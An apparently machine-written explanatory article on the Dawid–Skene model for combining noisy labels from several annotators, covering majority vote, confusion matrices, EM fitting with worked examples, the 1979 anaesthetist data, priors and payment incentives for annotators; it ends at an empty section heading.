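# The Dawid–Skene model of annotators who err differently: aggregating crowd labels and the difficulty of paying for them

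## Why labels from many annotators need a model of the annotators

The Dawid–Skene model is a statistical model for data in which several people or machines have classified the same items, each tends to make particular errors, and the correct answers are unknown. It uses the classifications alone to estimate both the correct answer for each item and the kinds of errors each classifier makes. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed it for patient records, where many entries are subject to measurement error and the patient's "true" response may be impossible to obtain. Much of the later interest has come from people who buy labels in bulk. They face a difficulty that the original model doesn't cover, because paid annotators may work more or less carefully depending on how the buyer pays them.

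An item is one thing to label, such as a photograph, an essay or a line in a medical history. An annotator is whoever or whatever labels it. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, counts human workers, trained algorithms and fixed decision rules as annotators. An item's true label is its correct class from a fixed list. The typical buyer of labels has thousands of items and a few imperfect labels on each, but doesn't know the true labels. Most annotators label only some of the items, since having every annotator label every item would cost too much.

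The clearest cases still come from medicine. In an example from the documentation of Stan, a programming language for statistical models, the annotators are diagnostic tests, the items are patients, and the classes are the presence or absence of a disease. Machine learning has the largest cases. The image collection ImageNet drove much of the progress in computer vision. Ibrahim and colleagues count about 14 million annotations in it, from some 25,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Online courses with hundreds of thousands of students have them grade one another's assignments, because no teaching staff could read every assignment.

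Developers of language models now pay people to compare pairs of responses and then train the model towards the preferred ones, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They also have language models judge the output of other models, often in panels that vote.

It is less clear that preference data have a true label. A patient either has the disease or does not, but two people who prefer different answers to the same question may both be reporting accurately. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, hold that such data typically have no true label. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume a hidden true preference for each comparison, but they describe it as a statistical summary of diverse judgements and do not insist on one objectively correct answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect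 Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines whether annotators had a preference before they were asked. If some responses express no preference, combining those responses cannot recover one. The methods that follow are therefore better justified for diagnoses than for preferences.

### What redundancy buys, and where majority vote fails

The obvious remedy for unreliable labels is to collect several labels for each item and combine them by majority vote. This method gives every annotator equal weight and chooses the label that most of them gave.

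Majority voting often works well. If there are two classes and three annotators each label 70 per cent of items correctly, with unrelated errors, their majority is right on about 78 per cent. *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers* (Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues, 2010) works out how this gain depends on the annotators' quality. Going from three votes to eleven adds little when annotators are already right 90 per cent of the time, and extra votes make the result worse when they are right less than half the time.

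Those figures assume annotators of equal quality. Suppose instead that one careful annotator, who is right on 90 per cent of items, and two careless ones, who are each right on 60 per cent, all label the same 1,000 items. The careful annotator gets 900 right, but on 144 of those both careless annotators are wrong and outvote the correct answer. On another 36 items, the careful annotator is wrong and the other two outvote the mistake. The majority vote is therefore right on 900 − 144 + 36 = 792 items, so the buyer pays for three labels per item and gets worse data than the careful annotator would have supplied alone.

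Even when the gap in quality is smaller, the majority can be right slightly less often than the best annotator. With three annotators whose accuracies are 80, 70 and 60 per cent, the majority is right 78.8 per cent of the time.

A buyer who knew the accuracies in the 90–60–60 case would avoid this mistake by always siding with the careful annotator, who disagrees with both of the others on 180 items and is right on 144 of them, or 80 per cent. But the buyer does not know which annotator is the careful one, and cannot check directly without an answer key.

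The labels themselves give some evidence of who is careful. The careful annotator will agree with each careless one on about 580 of the 1,000 items, while the two careless annotators will agree with each other on only about 520. Someone who is usually right tends to agree more with everybody, because the truth is what the annotators have in common. Turning these agreement rates into weights requires an assumption about how annotators produce labels, which is a model of the annotators.

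The assumption can also be wrong, and majority vote may then be safer. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives two examples. In one, most annotators are spammers, who label without regard to the item. Majority vote does badly because the spammers outnumber the experts, whereas a Dawid–Skene estimator can identify the experts. In the other, the items come in two types, and some annotators are expert in only one. The Dawid–Skene estimator puts most of its weight on those specialists and mislabels the items outside their specialty, while majority vote does fairly well.

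A more basic limit on redundancy is that annotators may make the same mistakes, which no choice of weights easily corrects. The calculations above assume that their mistakes are unrelated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this assumption on nine language models from seven developers, using 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The reference answer for each question was the majority among 100 people. The panel's majority matched it on 72.0 per cent of the questions, and the best single model on 71.8 per cent. The nine models erred together so often that Kohli estimates they were worth about two independent votes. All nine agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of them, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

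A buyer who looks only at the spread of the votes cannot see this problem. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that vote entropy, a common measure of disagreement in a panel, is zero for every unanimous verdict, whether or not the verdict is correct.

### Skill, bias and effort

There are at least three possible reasons why the two "careless" annotators in the example above are right only 60 per cent of the time. These reasons call for different responses, and which one applies matters a good deal once money is involved.

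Skill is how well an annotator can tell the classes apart when trying. A radiologist has more skill than a medical student, and a native speaker usually has more than a learner.

Bias is a tendency to favour certain labels. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users* (Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with student graders. An "accurate" grader gives the grade the essay deserves, an "extremal" grader uses only A and E, and a "contrarian" swaps good grades for bad. In preference data, Huang and colleagues mention annotators who avoid committing and mark too many comparisons as ties.

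A biased annotator can still be very informative. If the contrarian reliably swaps the grades, a buyer who knows this can swap them back and lose no information. Majority vote counts the swapped grades as votes for the wrong answer. A single accuracy score also does not show that a perfect contrarian is more informative than a guesser, since both can score poorly. The Dawid–Skene model therefore gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often that annotator gives each label for each true label.

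In simulations of annotators coding shop products for price statistics, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that Dawid–Skene recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote. The lead grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when the simulated annotators were biased, missing positives more often than they raised false alarms. The simulated annotators largely fit the model's assumptions, so these results show what the method can gain under good conditions.

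Effort is whether the annotator looks at the item. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, give the example of a worker screening images for objectionable content, who can examine each one or declare them all clean and collect the same fee. In their model, an annotator who makes no effort does no better than a coin flip, and one who makes full effort reaches a maximum accuracy set by their skill. Liu and colleagues model preference data similarly, with annotators who either consider a comparison carefully or pick at random. They do not assume bad intentions, since tired people save effort, especially when nobody is monitoring the work.

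In a table of past labels, low skill and low effort can look identical. An annotator who is right 60 per cent of the time may be doing their best on hard material, or may be reading one item in five and guessing the rest. The distinction hardly matters when combining existing labels, because the buyer should discount both in the same way. It matters a lot when buying the next batch, because better pay may well persuade a skilled annotator to read the items but will not quickly give a novice the skill they lack.

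As a first approximation, we can therefore treat skill and bias as fixed traits and estimate them from data. But effort is a choice, and it depends partly on the payment rule. Dasgupta and Ghosh credit David Evans, of the online-course company Udacity, with pointing out that students might grade a screening set as well as they can, to show that they are fit to grade, and then take less care on the homework that follows. Because the screening measures ability, it may overstate the quality of the work the buyer gets later.

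### Aggregation and mechanism design

The buyer thus has two separate tasks. The first is aggregation, which means inferring the true labels from reports annotators have already given. The second is mechanism design, a branch of economics, which means choosing rules so that people pursuing their own interests produce the result the designer wants. Here the rules are mostly payments, and the desired result is reports worth aggregating.

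In practice the same buyer has to settle both, along with many other questions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists some of the decisions involved in collecting preference labels: how many annotators to hire, whether to drop those who give too many unexpected answers, whether to check the work by agreement among annotators or against the designers' own answers, and whether to preserve disagreement or average it out. Developers make these decisions very differently, often without fully explaining why.

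Researchers long studied label aggregation and annotator payment separately. Dasgupta and Ghosh call learning annotators' fixed abilities "orthogonal" to their own problem of motivating effort. Four decades after Dawid and Skene, Agarwal and colleagues believed they were the first to connect the confusion-matrix literature with peer prediction, the practice of paying annotators by comparing their reports with those of other annotators.

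Understanding how to pay annotators requires two ideas from economics. Both depend on the distinction between an annotator's signal, which is what they privately perceive about an item, and their report, which is what they submit. Aggregation methods work on reports, but an annotator can submit a report that doesn't match their signal, or not acquire an informative signal at all.

A payment rule is incentive compatible if honest reporting gives an annotator the highest expected pay, under stated assumptions about what the other annotators do. Expected pay is the average over which items come up and what the others report. When labeling takes effort, the annotator weighs pay against effort, so the condition must also cover how much effort the annotator chooses to make. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses this broader version, in which the buyer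 can set only the contract and the annotator then chooses the best action for themselves under it.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each annotator, such that no annotator can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Suppose a buyer pays two annotators ten cents each whenever their labels on an image match. Half the images are clean, and an annotator who looks is right 90 per cent of the time, with errors independent of the other's. If both look and report honestly, they match on 82 images in 100 on average, and each earns 8.2 cents per image. If one stops looking and always answers "clean" while the other keeps working, they match only half the time, and each earns 5 cents. If each would accept less than 3.2 cents for the effort of looking at an image, neither gains by slacking alone, so honest work is an equilibrium.

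But suppose that both always answer "clean". They match on every image and earn the full ten cents without doing any work. Neither gains by starting to look at the images, since that would only produce mismatches, so this too is an equilibrium. It pays better than honesty, but the labels are worthless. Dasgupta and Ghosh therefore require both that working and telling the truth be an equilibrium and that blind agreement pay strictly less.

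## The Dawid–Skene model: one confusion matrix per annotator

Once the labels are in, the buyer can no longer affect the annotators' effort and only has to work out the true classes. Dawid and Skene started from a random process that could have produced such labels, which lets us reason backwards from the labels to the probable true classes.

### How the model generates labels

There are J annotators and K classes. For each item, the process draws a true label at random, choosing class k with probability ρₖ, the prevalence of that class. Each annotator who sees the item then draws a report from their own confusion matrix. Annotator j has the matrix Cʲ, whose entry Cʲ(k, l) is the probability that j reports l when the true label is k. If the true label is 3, the report comes from the third row, which gives a probability for each possible report and adds up to 1. A perfect annotator has ones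 down the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. (Some authors, including Ibrahim and colleagues, give the true classes the columns instead of the rows, so their matrices lie on their side compared with these.)

The careful annotator from the earlier example, who is right 90 per cent of the time, has the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) if the two classes are equally easy. Each careless annotator has (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6).

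Nobody observes the true label, so the probability of a set of reports has to allow for every class the item might belong to. Writing yᵢⱼ for annotator j's label on item i, we get

P(labels on item i) = Σₖ ρₖ ∏ⱼ Cʲ(k, yᵢⱼ)

where Σₖ adds over the classes and ∏ⱼ multiplies over the annotators. Multiplying the result over all items gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole dataset for a given choice of prevalences and matrices.

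Suppose the two classes are equally common, the careful annotator reports class 1, and both careless ones report class 2. The probability that the true label is 1 and the annotators give these reports is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072. The corresponding probability for true label 2 is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. These sum to 0.09, so we should expect this pattern on about 90 items in 1,000, of which about 72 belong to class 1.

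When an annotator skips an item, the product in Stan's *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models* has no term for the missing label. This is harmless as long as the annotator's choice of items is unrelated to the true labels. But workers on crowdsourcing platforms can often choose what to label and stop when they like, as Li and Yu (2014) note in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*. If they tend to skip items of one class because those are tedious, a missing label is evidence about the item's true class, which the formula ignores.

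The number of unknowns grows quickly with the number of annotators, J, and the number of classes, K. Each of the K rows in an annotator's confusion matrix has K entries that must add up to 1, so K − 1 of them are free. The class prevalences add another K − 1 unknowns, for a total of J·K(K − 1) + K − 1. With 100 annotators and five classes, the buyer has to estimate 100 × 20 + 4 = 2,004 numbers from the labels.

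Li and Yu warn that this flexibility often leads to overfitting on small datasets. With thousands of classes, the full model has far too many parameters to estimate reliably. Liu and Wang (2019) report in *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* that ImageNet has more than 15,000 categories. An annotator who could choose any of them would have a confusion matrix with about 225 million free entries, while the entire dataset has about 14 million annotations.

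### Inferring the true label when the matrices are known

Estimating those numbers is a separate problem, which Dawid and Skene solved by maximum likelihood. It helps to see first what a buyer who already had them would do. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an item belongs to class k, given its labels, is proportional to the term for k in the sum above:

P(class k | labels) ∝ ρₖ ∏ⱼ Cʲ(k, yⱼ)

The buyer chooses the class with the highest value. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log ρₖ + Σⱼ log Cʲ(k, yⱼ), which works like a vote. Each class starts with a score that depends on how common it is, each report adds a term to every class's score, and the class with the highest total wins. Liu and Wang compare this with the majority-vote score, in which a report adds 1 to the class it names and nothing to the others.

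With two classes, the calculation is easier to follow in odds. The odds for class 1 start at ρ₁/ρ₂, and each report multiplies them by its probability under class 1 divided by its probability under class 2. In the example, the classes are equally common, so the odds start at 1. The careful annotator's report of class 1 multiplies them by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each careless annotator's report of class 2 multiplies them by 0.4/0.6. The result is 9 × (0.4/0.6)² = 4, or 4 to 1 for class 1, even though the majority reported class 2. This matches the earlier count of 72 items against 18.

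These annotators are equally accurate on both classes, so the weight of each vote on the log scale is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the annotator's accuracy. The careful annotator's vote has weight 2.20 and each careless annotator's has 0.41, so it would take six careless annotators to outvote the careful one. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush with proving in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors, provided the annotators are independent, the classes are equally common and the accuracies are known. They also explain that when the accuracies must be estimated from data, no single rule is best for every possible set of accuracies.

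In the example, the weighted vote always matches the careful annotator's label, but the careless labels still change how sure the buyer should be. When the careful annotator reports class 1, its probability is 95 per cent if both careless annotators agree, 90 per cent if only one does, and 80 per cent if neither does.

The odds also depend on prevalence. If class 2 were four times as common as class 1, the odds of class 1 in the disputed case would start at 1 to 4 and end up even.

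Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through an example in which prevalence and individual error rates both affect the result. Class 1 makes up 20 per cent of items, so its prior odds are 1 to 4. Two annotators report class 1, and a third, more accurate one reports class 2. The two reports of class 1 together multiply its odds by about four, making them roughly even. The third annotator reports class 2 eight times as often when it is the true class as when it is not, which lowers the probability of class 1 to 0.11.

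Passonneau and Carpenter observe that the logarithm of a probability is at most zero but has no lower limit. If an annotator's matrix has a zero in some cell, a single report of that kind makes the class's log score negative infinity and rules the class out, whatever the other annotators report. A zero estimated from a handful of items could therefore rule out the correct class. To avoid this, they add a small fraction to every count.

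### When errors depend on the class

So far each annotator has been equally accurate on both classes, so a single accuracy would have worked as well as a matrix. The two accuracies differ for an annotator with the rows (0.95, 0.05) and (0.5, 0.5). If class 1 is "clean" and class 2 is "objectionable", this person rarely flags a clean image but misses half the objectionable ones.

A report of 2 is ten times as likely when the true class is 2 as when it is 1 (0.5 against 0.05), so it multiplies the odds for class 2 by 10. A report of 1 multiplies the odds for class 1 by only 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, because this annotator also says "clean" about half the images that are not. If the classes are equally common, the annotator's overall accuracy is 72.5 per cent. A buyer who used only that figure would multiply the odds for whichever class was reported by about 2.6, which gives much too little weight to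 reports of 2 and too much to reports of 1.

Some medical tests make one kind of error more often than the other. In the Stan documentation's example, puncture biopsies for breast cancer miss many cases but give few false positives, while mammograms do the opposite.

With two classes, a weighted vote can handle such annotators. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, show that the log odds are still a weighted sum of the reports plus a constant. In the example, switching the report from 1 to 2 changes the odds by a factor of 10 × 1.9 = 19, and the constant determines how that factor is split between the two reports. With three or more classes, how much a report shifts the odds depends on which two classes the buyer is comparing, so one weight per annotator is no longer enough.

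Passonneau and Carpenter found errors of this kind when they paid people on Mechanical Turk to label which sense of a word a sentence used. For the verb "add", they estimated that annotators were right on average 90 per cent of the time when the true answer was the first dictionary sense, but only 19 per cent when it was the seventh. For "help", one annotator often chose sense 1 where the true answer was probably sense 6. A buyer who knows this should treat that annotator's "sense 1" labels partly as evidence for sense 6.

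The extreme case is a contrarian, like the student grader who swaps good grades for bad. With the rows (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1), a report of 2 multiplies the odds for class 1 by nine, as a careful annotator's report of 1 would. On the log scale, the contrarian's weight is the careful annotator's weight with a minus sign. Passonneau and Carpenter caution that the model cannot distinguish truth from lies if too many annotators are contrary, but they saw no sign of such annotators in their data.

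An annotator who labels at random, saying "class 1" nine times in ten without looking, has two identical rows, both (0.9, 0.1). Each report is equally likely under both classes, so it leaves the odds unchanged. *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2011) defines a spammer as an annotator whose rows are all equal.

For two classes, they score annotators by adding the two diagonal entries, subtracting 1 and squaring the result. The careful annotator and the contrary one both score 0.64, the careless ones 0.04, and the spammer zero. Ranking by accuracy can instead put the spammer above the contrary annotator. If 90 per cent of items are in class 1, the spammer is right on 82 per cent of items and the contrary annotator on 10 per cent.

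### What the model assumes

The model assumes that every item has exactly one true label from the list. Ibrahim and colleagues note that this is doubtful for sentiment, artistic merit and even some medical diagnoses. The calculation still returns a most probable class for such items, but it is hard to say what fact that class describes.

The model also assumes conditional independence: once we know the true label, one annotator's report gives no further information about another's. This lets the formula multiply their probabilities, but the assumption fails when annotators share a source of error. If one careless annotator in the example had copied the other, their two votes would provide only as much evidence as one, and the odds for class 1 would be 6 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.

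People also apply the independence assumption to labels that don't come from humans. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies the same product of probabilities to labels from two language models. The nine models in Kohli's panel made many of the same mistakes, which is a reason to be wary of assuming that models err independently.

Each annotator's matrix must also stay fixed. *Streaming Bayesian Inference for Crowdsourced Classification* (2019) states this assumption for a simpler version of the model, in which a worker's accuracy is the same at all times and on all tasks. People who improve with practice, get tired or work harder for better pay violate it.

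Finally, the model assumes that all items in a class are equally hard for a given annotator. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states this as the condition that a response depends on the item only through its true label. Real items are rarely so uniform. In *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin*, Lefort, Charlier and colleagues (2022) show crowd-labelled photographs that include an aeroplane everyone recognised and a black cat's face that people often took for a deer's horns. The model uses the same row of an annotator's matrix for that cat as for any other. Raykar and colleagues similarly concede that some radiologists are particularly good at certain kinds of lesion.

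Annotators' errors are also not independent when some items are harder than others. Suppose two annotators each recognise 95 per cent of clear cat photographs and 55 per cent of murky ones, and half the photographs are murky. Their matrices contain only the average, 75 per cent. If their errors were independent at that rate, both would be wrong on 6.25 per cent of the cats, but both are wrong on 10.25 per cent because their mistakes fall mostly on the same murky photographs. The model will therefore be too confident when they agree. To correct for this, some later models, including the one in *Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing* (2015), add a term for the difficulty of each item.

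### Simpler versions

A buyer with little data can restrict the matrices. Li and Yu describe two restrictions and compare them with the general model by the number of free parameters per annotator. The last column below adds the four free prevalences.

| Version | Errors it allows | Free parameters per annotator | Total for 100 annotators and 5 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Any pattern | K(K − 1) | 2,004 |
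| Class-conditional | Accuracy varies by class, and all wrong labels are equally likely | K | 504 |
| One-coin | One accuracy for every class, and all wrong labels are equally likely | 1 | 104 |

With two classes, an annotator can give only one wrong label to each item, so the general and class-conditional versions are the same. Raykar and colleagues describe this two-coin model as an annotator with two biased coins, one for each true class, who tosses the coin for the item's true class to decide whether to report the truth. The annotator who missed half the objectionable images fits this model but not the one-coin model, which uses the same coin for both classes.

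In exchange for that loss, the one-coin model is easier to estimate and needs fewer items, as *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) shows. It probably suits annotators who differ mainly in how careful they are, but it does badly when annotators favour particular labels, like the student graders who gave only A and E.

The assumption about wrong labels can change the odds substantially. Suppose the careful annotator and the two careless ones have the same accuracies as before, but there are now five equally common classes. The careful one reports class 1 and the others both report class 2. If the truth is class 1, each careless annotator had only a 10 per cent chance of choosing class 2, since their errors are spread evenly over four wrong labels, so the probability of the three reports is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. If the truth is class 2, the probability is 0.025 × 0.6 × 0.6, which is also 0.009.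 The earlier odds of 4 to 1 are now even, because two people who err at random among four wrong labels seldom choose the same one. But if class 2 is the usual mistake for class 1, their agreement is much weaker evidence, and only the general model can account for that.

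## Fitting the model by maximum likelihood and the EM algorithm

A buyer who had an answer key could estimate the confusion matrices and the prevalences by counting. If an annotator labelled 50 items of true class 1 and called 10 of them class 2, the estimated probability that this annotator labels a class 1 item as class 2 is 10/50 = 0.2. These proportions are the maximum-likelihood estimates, the values that make the observed labels most probable.

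If the true labels were known, each annotator's confusion matrix could be estimated by counting their errors, and if the matrices were known, Bayes' rule would give the probable labels. When neither is known, the EM (expectation-maximization) algorithm guesses the labels, estimates the matrices from the guess, uses the matrices to improve the guess, and repeats. Dempster and colleagues formalised the general method in 1977 (Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian, 2018, *Fast Dawid-Skene*), and Dawid and Skene applied it to annotators two years later.

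### The two steps

The guesses are probabilities, where Tᵢₖ is the current probability that item i belongs to class k. An item with a 70 per cent chance of being in class 1 counts as 0.7 of a class 1 item, and the remaining 0.3 is divided among the other classes.

The M-step (for "maximization") estimates the parameters from these fractional counts:

Cʲ(k, l) = (sum of Tᵢₖ over the items j labelled l) / (sum of Tᵢₖ over all the items j labelled)

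ρₖ = (sum of Tᵢₖ over all items) / (number of items)

The E-step (for "expectation") applies Bayes' rule to every item, using the new parameters:

Tᵢₖ = ρₖ ∏ⱼ Cʲ(k, yᵢⱼ) / Σₘ ρₘ ∏ⱼ Cʲ(m, yᵢⱼ)

EM usually starts by setting Tᵢₖ to the share of item i's votes that went to class k. It's best to multiply the probabilities by adding their logarithms, as Stan does, because a computer's standard number format would round a product of 400 probabilities of 0.1 to zero.

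The likelihood never falls from one round to the next. To see why, write P(yᵢ, k) for the probability that item i is in class k and gets the labels it got. The item's log-likelihood is log Σₖ P(yᵢ, k). Because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, any set of probabilities Tᵢₖ gives a lower bound:

log Σₖ P(yᵢ, k) ≥ Σₖ Tᵢₖ log(P(yᵢ, k)/Tᵢₖ)

The two sides are equal when Tᵢₖ comes from Bayes' rule, so the E-step raises the bound until it equals the log-likelihood. The M-step then chooses the parameters that maximize the bound summed over all items. The log-likelihood can't be below the bound, so it must rise at least as much as the bound does.

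Implementations differ in when they stop the algorithm. By default, Crowd-Kit, a software library for combining crowd labels, stops after 100 rounds or when its measure of fit changes by less than 0.00001 (Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid_skene.DawidSkene*). Sinha and colleagues wanted to stop once no item's label changed, but on one dataset of 4,628 items the ordinary algorithm was still changing labels after 100 rounds, so they stopped when the prevalences changed by less than 0.0001.

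### Five items, three annotators

A small example shows how the algorithm works and how it can go wrong. Three annotators label five items. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the one-coin model and two classes known to be equally common.

| Item | A | B | C | Share of votes for class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
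| 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1/3 |

In the one-coin model, the M-step estimates an annotator's accuracy as the average probability that their labels are correct. For A this is (1 + 2/3 + 1 + 2/3 + 1/3)/5 = 0.73. The same calculation gives 0.80 for B and 0.67 for C.

The E-step converts those accuracies into odds of 2.75, 4 and 2 for A, B and C. A and B label item 2 as class 1 and C disagrees, so the odds for class 1 are 2.75 × 4/2 = 5.5, a probability of 0.85, up from the vote share of 0.67. B and C label item 5 as class 2 and A disagrees, so the odds for class 2 are 4 × 2/2.75 = 2.9, a probability of 0.74. Another M-step changes the accuracies to 0.77, 0.87 and 0.59.

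B is the only annotator whom the other two never outvote, so B gets the highest estimated accuracy. This pulls the probable labels towards B's reports, which raises B's accuracy further.

| Round | A | B | C | Probability, after the next E-step, that B is right on item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.800 | 0.667 | 0.744 |
| 2 | 0.772 | 0.870 | 0.593 | 0.742 |
| 3 | 0.816 | 0.912 | 0.561 | 0.750 |
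| 5 | 0.833 | 0.943 | 0.558 | 0.808 |
| 10 | 0.811 | 0.979 | 0.586 | 0.939 |
| 20 | 0.801 | 0.999 | 0.599 | 0.996 |

The estimates are converging to 0.8, 1 and 0.6. By the end, each round closes only about a quarter of B's remaining gap to 1, so when B's estimate moves by 0.001 in a round, it is still about 0.003 short of 1. A small change in a round therefore doesn't prove that the algorithm has nearly finished.

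In exact arithmetic, B's estimated accuracy never reaches 1, but a computer will eventually round it to 1, and further iterations can't change it. A zero chance of error rules out the class that B did not report, so B's label gets probability 1 on every item. The M-step then counts B as right on all five items and sets its accuracy to 1 again. A and C no longer influence the labels, and their estimated accuracies are just the rates at which they agree with B.

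The data don't justify such confidence. The probability of these 15 labels under the final estimates is about 0.000088, up from 0.000053 in the first round. But it is exactly the same if A is perfect, B is right 80 per cent of the time and C 40 per cent, and item 5 then belongs to class 1. These two sets of accuracies, along with their mirror images with the classes swapped, fit the labels best. The choice between the two depends on whether C is right more than half the time, and starting from vote shares implicitly assumes that C is.

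### The anaesthetists

*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes Dawid and Skene's own example, in which five anaesthetists rated the pre-operative health of 45 patients on a four-point scale, using a standard form completed for each patient. Anaesthetist 1 rated every form three times, several weeks apart, and the others rated each form once. All 315 ratings appear in the public code of NumPyro's *Example*. The model treats Anaesthetist 1's three ratings of each form as independent draws from one matrix, although a doctor may well remember a form or misread it the same way twice.

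With five annotators and four classes, there are 63 free parameters. The fit put 18 patients in class 1, 19 in class 2, five in class 3 and three in class 4. It gave nearly every patient a probability of 0 or 1 for each class, so the estimated error rates are close to simple counts against those classes. For Anaesthetist 1 the counts give:

| Fitted class | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 |
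|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (18 patients) | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (19 patients) | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 3 (5 patients) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 4 (3 patients) | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

All of these errors are off by one step on the scale, as we'd expect of competent doctors. In the two rare classes, they are all towards the lower number. But the bottom row is based on nine ratings of three patients, and it is not obvious that all three belong in that class.

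The 1979 fit gave patient 36 a 100 per cent probability of belonging to class 4, although four of the patient's seven ratings were 3 and the other three were 4. In *Maximum likelihood estimation of reviewers' acumen in central review setting*, Zhao, Boyett and colleagues (2011) considered such certainty very unlikely given how much the anaesthetists disagreed.

The ratings by Anaesthetist 2 explain it. This doctor rated only patients 2, 11 and 36 as 4, and those three make up the fitted class 4. The estimated chance that Anaesthetist 2 rates a class 3 patient as 4 is therefore zero, so a single 4 from this doctor rules out class 3. Patient 2 ended up in class 4 even though five of the patient's seven ratings were 3. Anaesthetist 2's ratings decide who is in class 4, just as B's labels decided the five items.

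Zhao and colleagues offer another explanation, that the prevalences are redundant parameters. Their modified method removes them and gives patient 36 a 73 per cent chance of being in class 3. But Pullin and colleagues also moved patient 36 to class 3 while keeping the prevalences, by adding a weak prior and averaging over plausible parameter values, so the zeros seem the more likely cause.

Four of the 45 patients (2, 12, 36 and 38) changed class in the refit by Pullin and colleagues, leaving patient 11 alone in class 4. The class was almost certain for 40 patients. So the 1979 labels mostly hold up, but the original fit gave the doubtful ones probabilities just as high as the rest.

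Dawid and Skene called EM a "slow but sure" way to obtain maximum-likelihood estimates. It is slow, and it is sure in the sense that the likelihood keeps rising, but the estimates it reaches may be overconfident and may not be the best available.

### Keeping estimates away from 0 and 1

The simplest protection is for the buyer to cap the estimates after each M-step, replacing any probability above, say, 0.99 with 0.99 and any below 0.01 with 0.01. Sinha and colleagues note that *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* proves its results for a "projected" EM algorithm, which limits the estimates in this way. A cap keeps estimates from getting stuck at 0 or 1, but it adds little uncertainty about the labels. In the five-item example, with B's estimate capped at 0.99, B's label on item 5 still has a probability of about 97 per cent.

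Smoothing adds imaginary observations to the counts. Passonneau and Carpenter used it to avoid zeros, but it also affects the estimates a lot for an annotator with few labels and hardly at all for one with thousands. If we credit each of the three annotators with one extra correct answer and one extra mistake, EM started from the vote shares now converges to accuracies of about 0.69 for A, 0.69 for B and 0.50 for C, and gives the two possible labels for item 5 equal probability. This seems to me a much better answer than 99.6 per cent, because two opposite solutions fit the data equally well.

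In Bayesian terms, the imaginary observations are a Dirichlet prior, a probability distribution over the possible rows of a confusion matrix. Pullin and colleagues' R package, rater, adds the equivalent of eight ratings to each row, of which 60 per cent are correct. With four classes, the prior in Stan's guide adds the equivalent of 13 ratings to each row, of which 77 per cent are correct.

If we apply rater's prior to Anaesthetist 2, taking the 1979 classes as given, the estimated chance of rating a class 4 patient as 4 drops from 1 to (3 + 4.8)/(3 + 8) = 0.71. The chance of rating a class 3 patient as 4 rises from 0 to (0 + 1.07)/(5 + 8) = 0.08. A rating of 4 then favours class 4 over class 3 by about nine to one, which the other doctors' ratings can outweigh.

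Such priors assume that annotators are mostly right, so they make it harder to recognise a contrarian who has labelled only a few items. Pullin and colleagues also warn that assuming 60 per cent accuracy is optimistic when there are a hundred classes.

*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* uses prior values of 2 for correct labels and 0.5 for each kind of error. Adding 0.5 to a count keeps the estimate above zero, but software that finds the single most probable matrix under a Dirichlet prior effectively adds the prior value minus 1, so a value of 0.5 pushes small counts towards zero. Pullin and colleagues had problems with values below 1 when fitting by optimisation, and rater warns users about such values.

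PyMC3's *The Dawid-Skene model with priors* uses a lighter prior on 500 items with known answers, five annotators and four classes. The prior adds two observations to each correct cell and one to every other cell. Majority vote gets 464 items right (92.8 per cent), and the Dawid–Skene model gets 479 (95.8 per cent). The fitted matrices show one annotator who is right about 93 per cent of the time and four who are much weaker, so unequal weights should help. The example draws thousands of parameter samples instead of running EM, and took 28 minutes.

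### Starting points and local optima

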